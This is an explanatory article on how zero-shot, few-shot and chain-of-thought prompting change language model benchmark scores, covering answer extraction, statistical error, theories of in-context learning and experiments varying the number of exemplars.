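# How zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting change the benchmark scores of general-purpose language models

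## What it means to test a model zero-shot, few-shot or with chain of thought

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking the model's responses. Developers publish benchmark scores with most new models, and researchers, customers and regulators use them to compare models. To run a benchmark, the evaluator turns each question into a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt may include solved examples, and it may let the model write out its reasoning before answering. Evaluators who make these choices differently can get different scores from the same model on the same questions.

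A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction, but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples, called exemplars, before the question. Evaluators usually state the number of exemplars, so "five-shot" means five, and "many-shot" means dozens to thousands. Exemplars do not change the model's weights (the numbers fixed during training). Any change they cause in the answers is called in-context learning, whereas fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights.

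The evaluator also chooses whether the model answers directly or first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). Either approach can be used with a zero-shot or few-shot prompt, so there are four basic conditions. Here they are for one arithmetic problem, whose answer is 27.

| Condition | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | Question: A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 18 more. How many rolls are there now? Give only the number. Answer: |
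| Few-shot, direct | Question: A shelf holds 40 books. Readers borrow 12 and return 5. How many books are on it now? Answer: 33. Question: A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 18 more. How many rolls are there now? Answer: |
| Zero-shot CoT | Question: A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 18 more. How many rolls are there now? Work through the problem step by step, then give the number. Answer: |
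| Few-shot CoT | Question: A shelf holds 40 books. Readers borrow 12 and return 5. How many books are on it now? Answer: 40 − 12 = 28, and 28 + 5 = 33. The answer is 33. Question: A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 18 more. How many rolls are there now? Answer: |

The few-shot prompts in the table have a single exemplar to save space. The few-shot CoT prompt contains no instruction to reason, but its exemplar includes reasoning, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. A zero-shot prompt can still include a good deal of guidance. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MMLU benchmark, opened even its zero-shot prompts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a named subject.

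### How a score is made

A benchmark score comes out of a short chain of operations. A template turns the question into a prompt, the model produces an output, a program finds the final answer in that output, and a marking rule compares it with the correct answer. The score is the average mark:

score = (1/n) × Σ mark( extract( M( P(xᵢ) ) ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of questions, xᵢ is a question and yᵢ is its correct answer. P is the prompt template, M is the model, and "extract" is the rule for finding the answer. On most tests discussed here, the mark is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the score is the share of questions answered correctly.

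In the baker example, a model given a CoT prompt might write "24 − 15 = 9, and 9 + 18 = 27. The answer is 27." A rule that looks for the number after "answer is" picks out 27, which matches the correct answer, so the question gets a mark of 1. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule of this kind for its harder successor to MMLU. Its program looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then for a second pattern beginning with "Answer:". If both searches fail, it picks an option at random, so a model can lose a mark solely because of how it phrased its answer.

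A model's MMLU score also depends on the averaging method. MMLU covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions, and its official script averages over all the questions. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that averaging the 57 subject scores instead shifts the result by several percentage points. They maintain lm-eval, a widely used program for running benchmarks, and complain that papers often omit such details.

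In the formula, only M stands for the model. A study of prompting changes P and keeps M and the questions the same. A comparison of two models should change only M, but evaluators do not always do this. In their main results, Wang and colleagues tested two Gemini models zero-shot and gave every other model five exemplars.

### Two ways of reading an answer

The first way works without the model writing anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The evaluator can therefore take each answer option in turn and compute how probable the model makes it as a continuation of the prompt. For an option a made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, following a prompt x, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up:

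log P(a | x) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

The option with the highest total probability counts as the model's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. If a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.20, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10, its answer is B, and it would get the same score for that answer if B's probability were 0.99.

Evaluators can score either the letter of each option or its full text. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes three layouts. In the cloze layout, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option. In the multiple-choice layout, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the evaluator scores the letters. A hybrid lists the options without letters and scores their full text. When full text is scored,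 each extra token lowers an option's total log-probability, which favours short options. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the total by the option's length, or by subtracting the log-probability the option would have without the question.

The second way is to let the model write and then extract the answer from the text, as in the baker example. This is the only practical course when a developer does not disclose token probabilities, and Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial services disclose few or none. It is also closer to ordinary use. The cost is a dependence on the extraction rule and, if the evaluator samples the output at random, some variation from one run to the next. (Majority voting, in which the evaluator samples several answers and keeps the most common, makes use of that variation.)

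The method used to read a model's answer can limit which prompting condition is tested. An evaluator who compares the probabilities of A to D straight after the question gets a direct answer, because the model has no room to reason. Chain-of-thought prompting requires the model to write out its reasoning. When one paper reports a direct score read from probabilities and another reports a chain-of-thought score read from text, the scores differ in marking procedure as well as in reasoning, so part of the gap may come from the marking.

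### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model is trained only to continue text. Given the baker question by itself, it may well write another question, since one question often follows another on a page of exercises. Qian and colleagues note that a base model can have trouble inferring the task from a short prompt, and that solved examples remove the ambiguity. They tested setups on 26 base models of 2 billion parameters (weights) and on three larger ones. Five-shot prompts gave consistently informative scores. The cloze layout suited the small models better, but the lettered layout became more competitive as model size increased.

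The early results on MMLU came from a model of this type. GPT-3, the largest model OpenAI offered in 2020, scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot, where guessing gives 25%. Its smaller versions stayed near 25% in both conditions, so exemplars did not visibly help them. Comparing probabilities also suits base models because it can detect some knowledge in a model that writes poorly or ignores the requested format.

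An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, so it will usually attempt the baker question when asked. An instruction such as "give only the number" can replace the exemplars a base model would need. Evaluators may still add exemplars to show the format or to keep results comparable with older ones. Instructions to reason step by step also make more sense with an instruction-tuned model than with a base model, which has not been trained to follow them.

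Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Developers train them to do this, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Given the zero-shot direct prompt from the table, such a model will probably still reason at length, even if the user sees only "27". Many of these models have a setting for how much reasoning to do, so readers need to know that setting as well as a label such as "zero-shot" to understand how the model was tested.

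### The benchmarks that recur

Seven benchmarks come up again and again in the research on prompting.

- MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Five questions per subject are set aside as exemplars, and 14,079 form the test proper.
- MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 fields. Most have ten options, and more of them call for reasoning than in MMLU.
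- GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, much like the one about the baker, with a number as the answer.
- MATH consists of competition mathematics problems. Many evaluators use a selection of 500, known as MATH-500.
- BIG-Bench Hard is a group of 23 tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater.
- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from outside the field score 34%, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). Developers often report a harder selection called GPQA Diamond.
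- MedQA takes its multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations.

Several of these benchmarks no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest level yet observed. By their index, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, including MATH-500, on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

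Several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score, though it concedes that developers can drop a test for reasons other than saturation. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. GPQA, which dates from late 2023, took longer to saturate, but by May 2026 Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described it as "clearly saturated". Models can still get questions wrong on a saturated benchmark, and the same article mentions a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed.

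It is less certain whether BIG-Bench Hard is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues list it among the unsaturated tests, but they also warn that public leaderboards often lack the newest models, so this classification may be out of date. MMLU-Pro initially left models plenty of room to improve. In mid-2024 the best model on it, GPT-4o, scored 72.6%, compared with 87.4% on MMLU, and later models have scored higher on MMLU-Pro.

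A better prompt can barely raise scores on a saturated benchmark, since a model that already scores 99% can gain at most one point. Large gains on GSM8K or MMLU therefore have to come from weaker, mostly older models, and these gains may not carry over to current models.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might have asked, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool. For marks of 0 or 1, a score s on n independent questions then has a standard error of

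SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A model that scores 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, about plus or minus 2.8 points, or roughly 67% to 73%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. At the same score, the interval is about plus or minus 4.2 points on GPQA's 448 questions and 0.8 points on MMLU's 14,079. The formula becomes unreliable on very small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it below a few hundred questions.

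A difference between two scores has a larger error than either score alone. If two models each score around 70% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the interval for the difference is about plus or minus 4.0 points. Experiments on prompting can narrow this interval because they usually test the same model on the same questions under both prompts. Questions that are hard under one prompt tend to be hard under the other, and Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of question scores, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 2.8 points. A three-point gain from a new prompt would then be just statistically significant, but it would not be if the scores came from separate sets of questions.

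Some benchmark scores are less precise than the number of questions suggests. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that answers one correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly. For one such benchmark, DROP, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, once the calculation accounted for this grouping. Random sampling of the model's output also adds noise, which an evaluator can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. These calculations all assume a fixed prompt template, so the confidence interval around a published score accounts for variation in the choice of questions but not in the choice of prompt.

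## Theory: why exemplars and written reasoning can change an answer

According to researchers, exemplars give the model evidence about which task it faces, while written reasoning gives it more steps of computation before it has to answer.

### Exemplars as evidence about the task

One influential theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities as evidence comes in. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe each document in a base model's training text as following an underlying pattern, which they call a concept. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a few-shot prompt. "Marie Curie was" has many possible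 continuations, but after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the most probable is "Polish".

With a finite list of concepts, the model's prediction is a weighted average:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Exemplars mainly change the weights, p(concept | prompt). If each exemplar is r times likelier under the right task than under the alternatives, Bayes' rule gives

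odds on the right task after k exemplars = prior odds × rᵏ

Suppose the prior odds of the right task are 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20, and each exemplar is three times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. One exemplar raises the odds to 3 to 4, and two raise them to 9 to 4. The table compares this case with one where the question or instruction already makes the right task likely, with starting odds of 9 to 1.

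| Exemplars | Probability of the right task, prior odds 1 to 4 | Probability of the right task, prior odds 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

Suppose both models answer 70% of questions correctly when they identify the task correctly and 25% otherwise. With the probabilities above, four exemplars would raise the first model's expected score from 34% to 68%, and the second model's from about 66% to 70%. The theory predicts that exemplars will do little for a model that already recognises the task. It also predicts a limit of 70% for both models, because exemplars identify the task without making the model better at it. This may be why exemplars did not visibly help the smaller versions of GPT-3 on MMLU.

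Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of exemplars grows, the model's predictions become as accurate as the task allows, provided that each exemplar carries enough evidence. Their condition is that, for every wrong concept θ,

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ* is the right concept, and KLⱼ measures how far the two concepts differ in their predictions for the j-th token of an exemplar. The terms on the right account for how prompts differ from ordinary text, since an ordinary biography does not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Longer exemplars make the condition easier to meet, because the wording of the questions, as well as the answers, provides evidence about the concept.

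The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, that this text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that produce one token at a time), and that the right concept is among those in the text. To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the exemplars. In-context learning failed when the prompts used concepts absent from training. In one setting, a few exemplars lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level before further exemplars restored it. The researchers attributed the drop to the distracting format of the prompt.

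Later versions of the theory need fewer assumptions. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), describes one in which the error is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of mixture components the model has to choose from and τ is the context length. However, *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work showing that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Under this property, a learner's predictions should not drift on average as it adds data drawn from its own predictions. It is therefore safer to treat the Bayesian account as an approximation than as a literal description of what a language model computes.

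### Recognising a task and learning one

In the account above, exemplars select a task that the model encountered in training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this task recognition and distinguishes it from task learning, in which the model learns a new mapping from inputs to answers. The two usually occur together, so the researchers altered the exemplars to separate them. They tested base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 text-classification datasets.

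In one condition they gave the exemplars random labels, so only task recognition could help. Even the smallest models scored above chance (by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3 with eight exemplars), in line with other experiments in which random labels did little harm. Accuracy did not improve much with larger models or more exemplars. In another condition they removed the task description and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "0" might stand for "positive" throughout a prompt. The model then had to learn the mapping from the exemplars. Small models gained little from extra exemplars, but large ones kept improving. With 16 exemplars, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with ordinary, correct labels.

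This suggests that a few exemplars should be enough for a familiar task such as answering multiple-choice questions, while an unfamiliar labelling scheme could benefit from many more, at least in a large model. However, Pan and colleagues studied only classification, and they acknowledge that matching symbols to known concepts could itself be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

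Exemplars can also help a model use information it has already extracted from the prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave models a list of fruits produced by a random walk over a hidden grid and asked them to name the fruit two places to the right of a given one. Adding solved puzzles to the prompt, with the fruits in other positions, improved accuracy on all nine models tested. The researchers could recover the grid from the models' internal activations about equally well with and without the solved puzzles. But erasing the grid from those activations hurt performance more when the prompt contained solved puzzles, which indicates that the models relied on it more. Matsutani and colleagues do not attribute the whole gain to this, since solved puzzles also allow shortcuts such as eliminating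 candidates. Still, their result goes beyond the simple Bayesian picture, in which exemplars only identify the task.

### Written reasoning as extra computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes all positions in parallel but needs the results of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential operations the model can perform before it produces a token, however long the question is. Once the model writes an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next pass can use it from the first layer. A model that writes T tokens can run about T passes in sequence.

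Suppose a row of five cups is rearranged by a long list of moves, each acting on the order the previous one left. Each step is easy for someone who writes down the order after every move, but naming the final order straight away means doing all the moves at once. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can find the final order for lists of every length.

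*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of steps it writes.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only those within TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits with counting gates can solve in parallel |
| About log n | At most those solvable with memory of about log n, which is a small extension |
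| About n | All those that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

They could not name a concrete reasoning problem that log n steps would help solve, so a very short chain may add little on a long problem. The positive results in the last two rows assume a simplified form of attention (the operation that combines information across positions) and a slightly altered architecture.

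Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result by a different method in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a transformer with T written steps can reproduce any Boolean circuit of T gates, because each written token can record the output of one gate. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel. The other three, including rearranging five objects, probably require sequential work. On the rearrangement task, models without written steps mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing among five options, and only models with written steps did well.

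Those models had also seen the intermediate results in training, which gave them extra information. Li and colleagues therefore trained other models to predict the same intermediate results, but did not let them use those results as input. On the three sequential tasks, these models did worse than the ones with written steps, so the extra training information does not explain the whole advantage. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the researchers scored the chain-of-thought models on predicting each token of a correct chain supplied to them, rather than on chains the models wrote themselves.

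These proofs show that a suitable transformer exists. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead prove a limit for any trained transformer. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a fixed-depth computation can reach on it. A model's accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling when its chain is replaced with filler text. They checked this on a task like the one with the cups, with 60 possible answers. Small transformers scored 100% with their chains on sequences of up to 128 moves. With filler they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained without chains succeeded only on short sequences, though deeper models could handle longer ones. Two-layer models failed at 16 moves and four-layer models at 64, while eight-layer models still scored 88.6% at that length.

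### Which tasks should gain

On this theory, written reasoning should help most when each step depends on the result of the previous one, as in multi-step arithmetic, algebra, tracking objects through a series of changes, or evaluating a nested logical expression. It should help little when the answer depends on recalling a fact or judging the tone of a review. Scores should therefore rise more on GSM8K and MATH than on the factual subjects in MMLU, and pooled experimental results do show gains concentrated in mathematics and logic. An instruction to reason should also make less difference to a reasoning model, because it writes out the steps without being asked.

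The theorems are much less informative about any particular benchmark question, because they concern inputs that grow without limit. The baker problem has only two steps, and a model with dozens of layers may manage both in one pass. A gain from written reasoning also doesn't prove that a task cannot be done in a single pass. On one of the tasks in He and colleagues' study, a fixed-depth computation can in principle reach 100%, but their models without chains reached only about 25% on the longest sequences because they did not learn the parallel method in training.

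The same difficulty affects their results on real benchmarks. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points when filler replaced the chains of four open-weight reasoning models. The ceiling of MATH-500 is unknown, and these models had learned to answer after reasoning, so the drop cannot be used to estimate how much an ordinary instruction-tuned model would gain from a CoT prompt.

Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that their positive results do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its written steps effectively. A more recent survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), still lists linking such theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

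### Exemplars, reasoning and instructions together

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, bring exemplars, written reasoning and the wording of instructions into one analysis. They measure a model's loss on a prompt as the distance between its output and that of an ideal model for the task. For a prompt unlike any in training, they prove that

loss ≤ O(κ^(L²)) × worst loss on prompts seen in training

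The number κ, which is greater than 1, grows as the prompt moves away from the training prompts. L measures how sharply the loss can change along the way, and ambiguous exemplars make it larger. In "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", the answer could be the capital or the largest city. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul, USA → ?" is less ambiguous because neither city is the capital. To test this, the researchers asked two Qwen models to name a sport associated with a country. The models scored 16% and 20% with eight ambiguous exemplars, and 56% and 60% with eight clear ones.

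For CoT prompts, the bound becomes a sum with one term for each reasoning step. A chain helps if it breaks the task into steps that the model already handles well and that the exemplars make clear, but a poor breakdown can make the answer worse. In an experiment on seven-digit addition, a small Llama model improved when the chain split the problem into six-digit and one-digit additions. When the steps still required seven-digit addition, the model did worse than with no chain. However, the researchers had trained the model on 500,000 examples of the better breakdown, which explains part of the difference.

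Their result on instructions extends the Bayesian account. If the exemplars are enough to tell the possible tasks apart, the difference that two instructions make to the probability of an answer is, with high probability, at most

2β × e^(−αN)

where N is the number of exemplars and α and β are positive constants. The earlier example shows why. Suppose a good instruction raises the prior odds on the right task from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1. With no exemplars, it raises the probability of the right task from 0.20 to 0.80. After four exemplars the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.997, so the instruction hardly matters. The result holds even for a wrong instruction, provided that it stays the same throughout the prompt. It fails when each exemplar comes with a different wrong instruction.

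The analysis assumes that the loss changes smoothly between the new prompt and a training prompt, and that training prompts cover part of the path between them. The result on instructions also assumes that training brings the model close to the ideal Bayesian predictor. Even if these assumptions hold, the inequalities only set upper limits on error, and a prompt that lowers the limit may not lower the error itself. Tong and colleagues do not provide values of L, κ, α or β for standard benchmarks. Their theorems give some reason to expect that clearer exemplars will help, but cannot be used to predict whether an MMLU score will rise by two points or twenty.

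## Experiments that vary the number of exemplars

In the simplest test of exemplars, an evaluator asks a model the same questions with zero, one, several or many exemplars in the prompt and compares the scores. Adding exemplars also changes which exemplars the prompt contains, their order and the prompt's length, so a good experiment has to separate these effects from the effect of the number of exemplars.

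### GPT-3 and the few-shot convention

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3 and set the pattern for later work. They trained eight base models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and tested each with no exemplars, with one, and with a larger number, usually between 10 and 100. The upper limit came from the context window (the longest text a model can take in), which was 2,048 tokens. For each test question they drew exemplars at random, in most cases from the task's training set. The largest model had these accuracies, in per cent:

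| Benchmark | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the best ending for a text | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

Exemplars nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions but barely changed its score on HellaSwag. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data.

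On LAMBADA, a prompt without exemplars does not show that the answer must be exactly one word. The largest model learned this from fifteen fill-in-the-blank exemplars. But a single exemplar lowered accuracy at every model size, and few-shot prompting cut the smallest model's score from 42.7% to 22.0%. The zero-shot prompt used a different format, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of the exemplars from that of the blank.

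Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models learn better from context. The gain from exemplars did not grow steadily with model size on every benchmark. On TriviaQA, it was 2.8 points for the smallest model, 15.7 for the model with 13 billion parameters and 6.9 for the largest.

These results help explain why few-shot prompting became the default. A single model with no task-specific training could come close to systems fine-tuned on thousands of examples, and it occasionally beat them. On TriviaQA, for example, GPT-3's few-shot score was above the 68.0% of a fine-tuned system that could also look up documents. However, the comparison with zero-shot prompting was slightly tilted towards few-shot prompting, because Brown and colleagues chose the number of exemplars that scored best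 on development data when a benchmark had a separate set.

### Hundreds and thousands of exemplars

In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) used the much longer context windows of later models to test prompts with up to about 2,000 exemplars on models of around 7 billion parameters. They used five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 possible labels, and averaged the results for each number of exemplars over ten random shuffles of the training data. With a version of Llama 2 that could read 80,000 tokens, increasing the number of exemplars from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points, and by 50.8 points on one dataset.

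Some of this gain is easy to understand, because when a task has 151 labels, a prompt with ten exemplars leaves at least 141 of them without an example. Bertsch and colleagues restricted the models' output to valid labels, so the improvement on these datasets did not come from learning which labels were allowed. They also tested two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on the 151-label dataset without the restriction. Accuracy levelled off early, and at least part of the initial gain came from the models producing fewer invalid labels.

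To find out how so many exemplars help, Bertsch and colleagues changed the models' attention so that each exemplar could draw only on those near it, while the question could still draw on all of them. On a set of banking enquiries, blocks of 50 exemplars were enough to recover 95% of normal performance. They infer that the model mostly finds relevant exemplars in the prompt and uses their labels, rather than learning a general rule from the whole set. In keeping with this, choosing relevant exemplars for each enquiry added 51.5 points when the prompt held one exemplar, but only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. They add that Agarwal and colleagues (2024), who studied many-shot prompting of Gemini 1.5 at about the same time, found gains over few-shot prompts in both classification and text generation.

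The gains were much smaller for an instruction-tuned model on tasks with few possible answers. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (October 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 questions from each of six datasets, with direct answers throughout. Average accuracy was 74.5% with no exemplars, 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. On elementary mathematics, the score rose from 54.5% with no exemplars to 62.5% with 100, but was 58.5% with 300. On BoolQ, where each yes-or-no question comes with a passage containing the answer, the zero-shot prompt scored highest.

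Krazius and colleagues found no significant differences, but they compared only the best and second-best configurations on each dataset and did not test whether exemplars were better than none. The six datasets together have 1,200 questions. If scores under the two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for a difference is about plus or minus 2.4 points, so the 3.3-point gain from 200 exemplars is probably real, though it is the best of three attempts. Most of the exemplars may have been redundant, since the average was 78.3% when a search program picked the five exemplars most similar to each question from a pool of 300.

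### From zero to eight exemplars

Most evaluators use far fewer exemplars than this. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five models with between zero and eight. In July 2026 they reported results on 200 news articles, which the models had to label as world, sports, business, or science and technology. They measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

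For a given class, P is the share of articles given that label that belong to the class, and R is the share of the class's articles that receive the label. The table gives the average over the four classes, with each model's best result in bold.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | **0.922** | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | **0.897** |
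| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | **0.866** | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | **0.877** | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | **0.907** | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The best number of exemplars ranged from zero to eight, but some of that variation could be chance. Neither Gemini Flash Lite nor GPT-4o-mini improved significantly on its zero-shot score, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting gains of this size would have required at least 700 articles. The three Llama models' scores changed much more. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.34 from a single exemplar, probably because it could already identify the topics and the exemplar showed what form the answer should take. Eight short news items take up a tiny part of its 128,000-token window, so Dwivedi and Soni's suggestion that eight exemplars overwhelmed its context capacity seems unlikely.

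A faulty parser (the program that extracts labels from answers) at first made the results for Llama 3.3 70B look much worse. It found no label in 19.5% of the model's zero-shot answers and 76% of its answers with five exemplars. A new parser raised the F1 score with five exemplars from 0.256 to 0.785. The apparent drop in F1 from using five exemplars instead of none shrank from 0.54 to 0.12.

Dwivedi and Soni blame long answers in which the label came at the end of an explanation. However, the code they print for the old parser searches for a class name anywhere in the output, so it would have found "World" in the answer they quote as typical. That answer is also longer than the 20 tokens they allowed. The new parser accepts the first class name it finds, so if a model mentioned "business" before giving "World" as its answer, the parser would record the answer as business. Part of the remaining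 loss could therefore still be due to marking errors.

The experiment's design causes further problems. With four classes, a prompt with one, two or three exemplars must omit at least one class, and a model may then use the missing labels too rarely. Llama 3.3 70B did worst with one to three exemplars and recovered somewhat with five and eight, when every class was present. Dwivedi and Soni instead suggest that a few exemplars prompt the model to deliberate rather than give a label. They did not test four exemplars, the smallest number that covers every class, and they report F1 scores by class only as averages over all the prompts. A test with four exemplars and separate class scores for each prompt would have helped to separate the two explanations. Missing classes cannot explain the whole drop, since Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout were still well below their zero-shot scores with eight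 exemplars.

Dwivedi and Soni also tested only one set of exemplars for each number, with the exemplars grouped by class. Each score in the table therefore depends on which exemplars they used and in what order, as well as on how many. Llama 4 Scout's score fell, rose, fell, rose and fell again as the number increased, and they suspect that the particular exemplars were responsible. Their significance tests account for chance in the articles but not in the exemplars. The tests show that one prompt with two exemplars was worse for Llama 3.3 70B than a prompt with none, but another pair might have done better.

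A stronger design uses several sets of exemplars for each number. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, drew ten sets for each of six numbers from 1 to 32, and balanced the answers within each set where they could. Their models answered questions about images, some of which showed something unusual, such as a peacock with three legs. Sixteen exemplars raised the accuracy of five models with roughly 30 billion parameters by 9.7 to 30.3 points. A larger model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on the unusual images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. Both kinds of image had the same question format, so the exemplars must have done more than show the model how to phrase an answer. They seem to have shown it that the task was to count the legs in the picture rather than recall how many legs a peacock has. This is close to the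 task recognition that Pan and colleagues describe.

Evaluators can also set the number of exemplars per class, so that every class appears in the prompt. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) does this for predicting which students will drop out of online courses. F1 was 0.84 with no exemplars and dipped slightly with one per class. It then rose to 0.89 with three and 0.90 with five, but fell again with 10 and 20. Adding exemplars can therefore lower performance even when the prompt covers every class.

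### Exemplars with written reasoning

The exemplars in most of these experiments contained a question and an answer but no reasoning. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested prompts with 16 to 128 worked solutions, in a paper from May 2026. They used geometry and number theory problems from MATH, among others, and questions about detective novels. Worked solutions take up a lot of space, and one in geometry can be about 30 times as long as a banking enquiry with its label. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of two reasoning models with the exemplars in their original order:

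| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, detective novels | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
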